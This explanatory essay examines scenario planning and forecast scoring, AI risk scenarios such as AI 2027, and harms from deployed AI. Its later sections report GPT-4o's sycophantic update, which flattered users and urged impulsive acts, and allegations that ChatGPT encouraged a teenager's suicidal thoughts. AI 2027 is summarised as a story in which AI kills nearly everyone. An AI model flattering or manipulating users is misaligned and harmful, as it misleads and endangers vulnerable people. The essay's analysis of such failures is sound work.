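*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that American and French government agencies began using scenario planning in the 1950s for policies whose effects would last decades. The oil company Shell took it up in the late 1960s, and other companies noticed when Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. Planners typically write three or four stories about how the world might look in, say, thirty years, and then ask how a factory or a pipeline would fare in each.

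Scenario planners describe possible futures without claiming that any of them will come true. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* recommends the method as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision, arguing that managers who can imagine a wider range of futures are better prepared to exploit surprises. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) also recommends it, but argues that companies get the full benefit only if they keep doing it and connect it to their other processes.

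These claims are hard to test. A planner who describes four futures hasn't failed when three of them never happen, and a company's later profits depend on far more than its planning method. Most researchers have therefore measured whether scenarios change people's judgments, which is easier than measuring whether they improve them.

### Whether scenarios widen judgment

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their forecasts. MBA students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, with a range for each to show their uncertainty. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which would normally be an improvement because people's ranges tend to be too narrow.

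Schoemaker argues that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. Detail makes a story seem more probable than it is, as in the conjunction fallacy, and this offsets people's overconfidence in the future they already expected. But the two errors cancel only if they are about the same size, and a planner can't know whether they are. The method can also backfire. When Schoemaker asked people for reasons why an extreme outcome might happen, their ranges sometimes shrank, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, apparently because they found their own reasons hard to believe. A safety team that can think only of far-fetched routes to a catastrophe might likewise become more confident that there won't be one.

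*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) included a control group, which Schoemaker's study lacked, and found something close to the opposite. Its 186 participants read two scenarios, one or none, then forecast a quantity such as the world's population over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were just as confident as those who read one. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished this confidence from people's uncertainty about the quantity itself, which varied with the number and type of scenarios. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to, since a person can give a wide range and still feel sure of having thought the question through.

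Showing people an opposite scenario doesn't necessarily make their forecasts more moderate either. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand or the level of a stock index in a best or worst case. Those who also saw the opposite case made more extreme forecasts for the original one, even though the two cases describe different conditions and seeing one should not have changed the forecast for the other. An AI company that presents a utopian scenario alongside a catastrophic one for balance may make the catastrophe look worse.

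Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing between investments such as highways, rail lines and ports. The agencies invited executives, planners and other experts on the region. Each expert received one scenario at random, discussed it with a group and judged how useful the investments would be in that scenario. In the afternoon the groups compared their results.

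The experts' average confidence barely changed at the second workshop, from 81.1% before the exercise to 81.4% after it, even though 198 of 285 individual judgments changed. After the morning session, experts tended to change their judgments in line with their group's scenario. When the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favored the investment, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgments, about half the overall rate.

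This suggests that a single scenario leads experts to favor investments that would suit it. The evidence is a little circular, though, because the groups' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. An expert who had come to like a rail line for some other reason would have helped classify it as useful. There was also no control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds.

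A third workshop came closer to testing what planners promise. The share of the experts' choices that went to the least flexible strategy, which committed the agency to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share for a much more flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. Shifting toward flexibility is sensible when several futures are possible. Similarly, a health ministry that doesn't know whether chatbots will mostly give wrong doses or mostly miss strokes might pay for a reporting system that would catch both.

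### How to score a forecast

If an assessor does give a probability, researchers can check it against what happened. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. For a question with several possible outcomes, it is

B = Σ (fₖ − oₖ)²

where fₖ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome k, and oₖ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who says that an event is 90% likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Always saying 50% earns 0.5. (Some researchers halve these numbers, so that the worst score is 1.)

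Because the Brier score squares forecast errors, forecasters expect the lowest, and therefore best, score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p but reports q expects a score of 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. For example, someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.60 for reporting 100%.

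Forecasting scores, like calibration, mean little without many forecasts, and each question needs a clear answer within a reasonable time. Forecasters can be scored on "Will this model give a wrong dose in the next 10,000 questions?" but not on "Could AI cause a catastrophe?", because no outcome would show that the answer was wrong.

### Canada falls apart, in 158% of futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book is best known for dividing experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were the better forecasters. Tetlock tried some scenario exercises because they ought to help hedgehogs by making them think more like foxes.

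Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes Tetlock's exercise on whether Canada would break up, a question debated around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence. When experts considered only the basic outcomes, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then had them consider more specific paths, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Their probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes.

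Unpacking also affects people who study politics for a living. In a chapter-by-chapter review also called *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more for experts than for people outside their specialty, and more for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. Econlib (2006) reports that the effect was strongest among foxes who specialised in the topic. They knew enough to make each path convincing and were open-minded enough to take it seriously, while hedgehogs tended to dismiss odd paths.

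Dividing every probability by the total, so that they add up to 100%, doesn't undo the distortion caused by considering scenarios in detail. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster initially gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of surviving. She then works through half a dozen routes to a break-up, gives them a combined probability of 78%, and leaves survival at 80%. Dividing by the total of 1.58 gives a break-up a probability of 49%. Canada survived, so her Brier score worsens from 0.08 to 0.49.

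Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. LeCompte writes that when Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs mostly went back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the proportions they had produced during the exercise. According to Collins, the foxes lost their advantage as a result and ended up about as inaccurate as the hedgehogs.

LeCompte rightly calls the evidence on accuracy limited. Probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake whatever happens to Canada, but the loss of accuracy depends on the outcome. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to appear to reduce accuracy. The same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have made the same experts look more accurate. Thinking through scenarios of how things might have gone differently also partly corrected people's tendency to remember their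 old forecasts as better than they were.

### A trial of scenario training

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test as part of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Mellers's team, recruited volunteers and randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes. Some volunteers worked alone and others in teams.

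Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates.

| First-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
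| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

(Average Brier scores at different stages of a question, for questions open at least a month. Lower is better.)

Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and those with probability training were the most accurate. Scenario training seems to have helped mostly in a question's first week. By the middle two weeks, its benefit had disappeared in both groups in the table, while the benefit of probability training remained. Mellers and colleagues didn't test this pattern separately, but it makes sense. Imagining possibilities may help most when there is little news to go on, as is usual when someone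 assesses a new AI system.

This result looks more favorable to scenarios than the Canadian exercise, but the module also included warnings against two mistakes Tetlock had seen there, overpredicting change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. The trial can't separate the effect of imagining futures from that of the warnings, so an assessor who wants to use scenarios should probably adopt both.

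The training had modest effects. Tetlock told a class hosted by Edge (2015) that about an hour of it had improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and he thought practice mattered more in the long run. By the last week a question was open, working in a team helped more than either scenario or probability training. For the second year, the researchers dropped scenario training and kept probability training, which again improved accuracy.

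### What words lose

Many organisations call a risk low, medium or high instead of giving a number, which can mislead readers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. Their written report told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took that to mean the odds were good.

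Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters' exact numbers contain real information or only false precision. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made for the Good Judgment Project and rounded them to match different vocabularies. With three levels of confidence, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%, the middle of its range. They then recalculated the Brier scores.

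| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

(Average increase in error after rounding. The seven phrases are the ones American intelligence analysts use, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".)

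Superforecasters, the best 2% of each year's participants, lost the most accuracy from rounding because they were often justifiably close to certain. If one of them gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, her error is tiny. Rounding her forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three levels, makes the error about seventy times larger. A few such questions inflate the average losses, but even the superforecasters' median loss with three levels was 55%.

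Most people's forecasts lose almost no accuracy when expressed in seven well-chosen phrases, but they lose a good deal when expressed in only three levels. This is a problem for the colored low-medium-high tables common in risk management, particularly when they cover catastrophes. A three-level scale puts a 1% chance and a 30% chance of disaster in the same category, though few people would respond to them in the same way.

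Nobody in the tournament made forecasts in words, so the study measures how much accuracy is lost by rounding, not how people would have used the phrases. The forecasts also covered an average of only 76 days. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about outcomes up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster over time on topics where expertise had not helped in the shorter forecasts. A similar comparison could be made for AI. If specialists can't beat informed outsiders at predicting next year's systems, there is less reason to trust their exact percentages for 2035.

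### Climate storylines

Some climate scientists use detailed scenarios and deliberately don't estimate how likely the whole sequence of events is. In *Storylines* (2018), Theodore Shepherd and colleagues define a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of past events or of a plausible future. They ask what would drive the events, whether those drivers are plausible, and what would follow.

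Storylines suit fields where researchers understand some parts of a problem much better than others. Climate models consistently show that a warmer atmosphere holds more moisture, but their projections often differ on how winds and storm tracks will shift over a particular region. If half of the models project a wetter valley and half a drier one, the average shows almost no change, and a water company that plans for the average is prepared for neither outcome. Two storylines, one wet and one dry, would serve it better. Shepherd and colleagues also argue that people respond more readily to events than to probabilities, and that a planner can start from a weak point, such as a particular dam, and work backward to the weather that would break it.

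Scientists can also treat past disasters as scenarios. Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd argued in 2015 for taking a storm such as Hurricane Sandy as given and asking how much worse warmer water and higher seas had made it. Stott, Karoly and Zwiers objected in 2017 that this approach leaves out part of the risk. Warming might make a storm's rainfall heavier but the weather pattern behind it rarer. Someone who heard only that climate change had worsened a flood could conclude that such floods were becoming more common when they weren't.

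A storyline addresses how bad the effects of a given storm would be, not how often such storms occur, but readers may confuse the two questions. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose extreme values for the forces in a scenario. Those asked for extremes that were "still plausible" gave much the same values as those asked for ones that were "still probable". If people hear "plausible" as "fairly likely", then leaving out the probability won't stop them from assuming one.

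AI storylines are also less constrained than storylines about storms. The laws of physics rule out most imaginable storms. Chip production and electricity supply put some limits on AI storylines, but no established theory predicts what goals a much more capable system would have or how a government would react to it.

### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, includes forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, an invented company called OpenBrain builds systems that automate programming by early 2027 and then AI research. China steals one of the models. By the end of the year, AI is far more capable than any human, and from there the scenario has two endings. In one, the race between the United States and China continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other,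 the Americans slow down and build a safer system, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

Separate papers accompanying AI 2027 gave its authors' estimates for computing power, security and the arrival of each kind of AI. The authors described 2027 as roughly their most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The title therefore wasn't quite their central forecast, though many readers took it as one. A year can be the most likely one even if the event has less than an even chance of happening by then.

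By the conjunction rule, a scenario with this many dates, thefts and political decisions has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. That is true of every detailed scenario, including the sensible ones, so it is a weak objection by itself. It matters more whether the conclusion still holds when the details change. The theft could happen in another month, or not at all, without affecting the ending much. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenged a detail that does affect the ending. He argued that, in the scenario, AI's powers of attack grow explosively while everyone else's defenses against pandemics, hacking and manipulation stay about the same. If defenses improved too, the AI could not kill everyone so easily.

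Others attacked the forecasts. Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that they weren't grounded in scientific evidence. The most specific criticism came from a blogger called titotal, who examined the model behind the date for automated programming. One version assumed that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T months, then all the doublings that will ever happen fit into

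T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

In the model, if the length of tasks AI can complete takes five months to double the first time, AI could complete tasks of unlimited length in 50 months. This held for almost any starting point, so today's abilities had little influence on the forecast. The forecasters corrected some errors in response to criticism and later replaced the model.

The early predictions in *AI 2027* came true late. The scenario predicted that programming agents would score 85% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by mid-2025, but the best models then scored about 75%. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

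It's hard to say how much this should count against them. The story gives one value for each benchmark and no range, so a reader can't tell whether 75% should have surprised them or was well within what they expected. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence about the part that matters most, since AI could advance exactly on schedule and never try to harm anyone.

By early 2026, the AI Futures Project expected the main milestones later than it had at publication. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) then shortened the forecasts sharply, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All the update's authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a great deal. Their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range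 from 35% to 65%.

The scenario's dates, which for a while seemed too early even to its authors, are again close to their central estimate. This reflects a revised forecast, not an observed outcome. Unlike the story, these probabilities can soon be scored. If such AI arrives in time, an author who said 65% will get a Brier score of 0.245 and one who said 35% will get 0.845. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed.

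### 272 experts and no shared story

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk, from false information to weapons, without telling a story about any of them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

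For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% if organisations and governments took no new measures.

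| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts may not all have been estimating the same thing. One might have pictured an engineered pandemic and another a stock market crash, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage would count as catastrophic. Treating these thresholds as equivalent values each life at $100,000, much less than rich countries' governments use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

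The paper acknowledges most of these problems, including that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify or imagined different causal routes to the same threshold. The second column of figures has a further problem because the survey described the new measures in a single sentence, so each expert had to guess what governments would do. Reading other people's reasons between rounds must have helped somewhat, but the experts never had to agree on a causal route.

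The risks overlap too. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Adding the probabilities would therefore be wrong, and a total well over 100% doesn't show that the experts made Tetlock's 158% error. If we treat the averages as one person's beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5%, the highest single figure, but it could be almost anything above that. For example, eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this overall probability and warn against inferring it, since the catastrophes are probably correlated.

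Definitions also make it hard to check the figures against other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one tournament required 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but for an estimate of 10%, that allows anything from 1% to near certainty. The experts weren't proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Some of them also seem to have considered things other than severity when they named their top concerns, since relying too much on AI came eighth among those concerns but only twentieth in severity.

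*AI 2027* is specific enough that people who disagree with it know what they are disagreeing with, but it covers only one narrow path (two, counting both endings). The panel's 21.5% is meant to cover every path through which dangerous capabilities could do enormous harm, so a reader could consistently accept that figure and find the story absurd. Nobody can use the story to check the figure without estimating what share of all the dangerous paths resemble it.

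Future panels could test how much it matters that experts are not given a specific scenario. Half the experts would estimate the total risk, as in 2025. The other half would first read about one specific path, such as the theft of a model followed by an attack on a power grid, and then give separate probabilities for that path and for everything else. If the second group agreed about the path but not about the rest, much of the disagreement would probably come from experts imagining different scenarios. If the second group's two probabilities added up to far more than the first group's total, the study would have reproduced for AI what Tetlock found in forecasts about Canada.

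## Individual cases and overall rates in deployed AI systems

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked yet, but hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Some of these systems have been involved in serious harm, and their operators publish performance figures. These figures sometimes show that a frightening case is rare, but a single case can expose a fault that they don't reflect. We can't determine, even from the cases and figures together, how many distressed users chatbots have harmed.

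### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers pleased people at the expense of being honest or useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

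The update had done well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behavior. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

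A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI judged the test by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how they used the product. It had also just started using the thumbs ratings as a training signal, and it now thinks they can reward agreeable answers. The test therefore measured much the same thing as the training had encouraged, and a more flattering model might well have scored higher. The rule of three deals with tests that are too small, but testing ten times as many users here could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

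OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test measured it directly, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. As with the fault tree that left out the battery, good results in every listed category made it easy to overlook the missing one.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

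We should be careful about concluding that testers' hunches are reliable, because OpenAI doesn't say how many testers felt uneasy or how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If some testers had disliked all of them, their dislike of this one was very weak evidence of a problem. A hunch is more useful as a reason to run another test. OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

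### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the American road safety regulator, the taxi braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

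A careful human driver might also have failed to avoid the first impact, but would almost certainly not have driven on with someone under the car. The collision therefore exposed a dangerous fault that could recur in any car with the same software. Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and, a month after the collision, recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) reports that California suspended the company's license. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) adds that another state regulator fined Cruise $112,500 and that the injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

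The $1.5 million federal penalty was for Cruise's crash reports, not its driving. The day after the incident, Cruise gave NHTSA a video of all of it, but its written report that day left out the dragging, as did a second report on October 11. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about it from the start, but the two sides settled, so no court ruled on that claim.

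### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, a driverless taxi service, publishes its crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers in the same cities. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
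| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

(Crashes per million miles, from Waymo.)

The published differences imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. A count as small as three could be partly luck, but even if Waymo's long-run average for that distance were nine, it would still be far below 58.

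If the car in San Francisco had belonged to Waymo, the collision would have raised that total from about three to about four. The table would look almost the same, and it would not show that the car had dragged a woman along the street. Someone who knew only about the collision might think that driverless taxis in general are more dangerous than human drivers, but the best evidence strongly suggests that Waymo's are safer.

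### What the crash rate can't settle

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison. The US averages a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would be compatible with a rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the national average.

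Waymo has tried to fill this gap by simulating fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but because the simulations cover only crashes that humans had, they can't reveal new kinds of accident, such as a car that drives on with someone underneath it.

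The size of the difference also depends on which drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Waymo uses all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the taxis make today's roads safer, but it is a low standard for a professional driver. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

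The human figure for injuries also includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can create a much larger error. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the first figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

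The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

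The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its comparison to account for its cars driving more often in the parts of a city where people crash most. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis should therefore be cautious about relying on another city's percentage, though both analyses support the conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer people overall.

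Both analyses also depend on crash reports that the companies write themselves. To explain the whole difference, Waymo would have to be hiding about 840 crashes with injuries, which seems very unlikely because injured people can call the police or hire a lawyer. The Cruise case suggests that incomplete reports are a subtler problem. Cruise reported the collision within a day, so any count of crashes would have included it, but it left out what the car did afterwards. No crash rate would have shown that, even if Cruise had reported it.

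Another weakness is that the rate combines every version of Waymo's software since the service began. A bad update released last week would hardly change an average over 271 million miles, just as a faulty version of GPT-4o that lasted a few days would hardly affect ChatGPT's average for the year.

In September 2026 Waymo announced, based on its crash rate, that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. To get this number, it took the estimated difference in crashes and assumed at least one injured person in each. It also assumed that an average human driver would otherwise have driven the same miles, though some passengers might have taken a train or stayed at home. Even if the estimate is right, nobody can identify any of the 841, and they don't know that they avoided an injury, so they can't describe what happened to them as the woman in San Francisco can.

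### Chatbot users in distress

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that the company didn't intervene. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It argues that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards. These are the arguments of two opposing sides, not the findings of a court. (He died two weeks before the April update to GPT-4o, so the update can't have contributed.)

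In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's estimate only describes the state people appeared to be in when they wrote to ChatGPT, though it is sometimes taken as a count of the people ChatGPT has harmed. The figure could be the same whether the chatbot helped all of them, harmed many of them or made no difference. It is also an uncertain measure of distress. Such conversations are rare, so a small change in how OpenAI's software identifies them could change the estimate a great deal, and it misses people who hide their intentions.

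Counting cases like Adam Raine's wouldn't show whether ChatGPT causes suicides, because some users would die by suicide anyway. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same risk as everyone else, about 1,400 of them would die this way every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some would have talked to it in their last days, and their families might find replies that look terrible in hindsight. There could therefore be dozens of such cases even if the chatbot caused no deaths.

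The 0.15% figure and the lawsuit would also be compatible with a chatbot that causes many suicides. Even a 1% increase in suicides among its users would mean about 14 more deaths a week, or more than 700 a year, but would barely change the total. The same evidence would be equally compatible with a chatbot that prevents that many.

OpenAI also tested its updated model on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%, which is an improvement on hard conversations, at least by OpenAI's definition of good behavior. It would be wrong to conclude from the remaining 9% that ChatGPT fails 108,000 of 1.2 million people each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and the model probably fails less often in ordinary ones.

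To estimate how many people a chatbot harms, researchers would need to compare similar people who had different experiences with it. For example, OpenAI could give some randomly chosen users a new safeguard before everyone else and then compare what happened to the two groups. But companies rarely learn what happens to a user after a conversation ends, and linking conversations to medical records would raise serious privacy questions. Even a very large trial might include too few deaths to give a clear answer.

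A single case can show how a safeguard fails better than an overall rate can. A court can examine the full conversations, establish what the company's software detected and ask why nobody acted. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Testers can't find that weakness with single-message conversations, however many they run.

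### Right once and right every time

An average can hide unreliable behavior even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Suppose two chatbots each answer 98% of questions about drug doses correctly. The first always gets the same 2% of questions wrong, perhaps those about one blood thinner. The second has a 2% chance of getting each question wrong.

The first chatbot is safe for most patients but dangerous for anyone who takes that blood thinner, and asking again won't help them. But once testers find the fault, engineers know what to repair. The second chatbot puts everyone at some risk. Someone who asks it 50 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, but asking each question twice would expose most of the errors. Both chatbots have the same average error rate, so a hospital can't tell from that rate which problem it has.

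*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of difference in 18 models. The Google team wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill in slightly different ways. Each model answered every question six times.

To measure consistency, the team calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. If c of the six answers are right, the chance is

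C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model with five right answers out of six is 83% accurate on that question, but its chance of four right answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four related questions gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

| Model | One answer right | Four answers to one question right | All 16 answers right |
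|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

(A selection from the 18 models.)

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Like the first invented chatbot, GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same few questions repeatedly. It gave four right answers in a row 97.5% of the time, compared with the roughly 91% expected if its errors had been spread randomly. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

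A small change to a question could greatly affect how often models got it wrong. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Models gave 78 wrong answers out of a possible 108 on that version, and 11 on the other three combined. A benchmark that included only one of the easier versions would have made the problem look nearly solved.

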